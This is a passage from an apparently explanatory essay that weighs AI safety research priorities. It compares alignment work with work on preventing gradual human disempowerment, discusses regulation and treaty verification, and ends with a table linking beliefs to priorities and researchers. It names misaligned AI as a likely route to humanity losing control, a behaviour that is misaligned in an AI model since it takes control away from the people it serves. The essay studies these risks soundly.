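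Someone pessimistic about Phase 2 therefore has more to gain from improving it, but only if research can improve it about as easily as Phase 1. That is doubtful, because alignment researchers can test their methods on existing systems, while nobody can yet test a plan for a society that doesn't need people. Mowshowitz thinks it would be much harder to stop people from using advanced AI than to stop companies from developing it, which is a reason for anyone worried about Phase 2 to act during Phase 1. Another reason is that legislators may decide, long before anyone solves alignment, whether AI systems can own property.

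Others argue that this is mainly a job for politicians. A commenter on Critch's ratings had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of it containing AI. The company had to document every step of development, and a regulator could inspect the records and keep the product off the market. Governments could impose the same rules on other AI companies without waiting for advances in computer science. This weakens Critch's claim that research makes regulation possible, at least for rules about how companies keep records and test products. It is a weaker objection to research on verifying a treaty, because a country can't easily demand its rival's records.

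Another objection is that people will have strong reasons to protect their own influence, so researchers can work on other problems instead. A defender of the 2025 paper called this a fallacy, since real problems don't automatically get solved. The objection is stronger for losses that people notice, such as unemployment, than for losses they may not notice, such as a ministry no longer reading letters from people like them.

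Critch's worry that better alignment will speed up delegation is plausible, since people hand more work to systems they trust. But if researchers avoided alignment work for that reason, people might delegate just as much to less trustworthy systems. The worry is a better reason to start work on accountability and verification now than to stop work on alignment. How each researcher should divide their time depends on their view of the risks and their skills.

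| Belief | Priority it supports | Who holds a similar view |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI is the likeliest way for everyone to lose control | Single/single alignment | Greenblatt |
| Companies will do most of the necessary alignment work in order to sell products | Accountability, interpretability and computational social choice | Critch |
| Rivals would make better agreements if they could verify them | Ways to inspect AI systems without revealing trade secrets | Critch |
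| People could protect their own influence with good advice | AI advisers loyal to individual users, and access to retrain companies' models | Greenblatt |
| Existing institutions could cope if people improved them | Law, regulation and public administration | Christiano |
| A longer period of people and AI working together would help | Tests and tools for human-AI teams | Douglas |
| Institutions will stop serving people they don't need, even if each AI system is loyal | Measuring human influence, temporary limits on AI, and research on aligning whole societies | Kulveit and colleagues |
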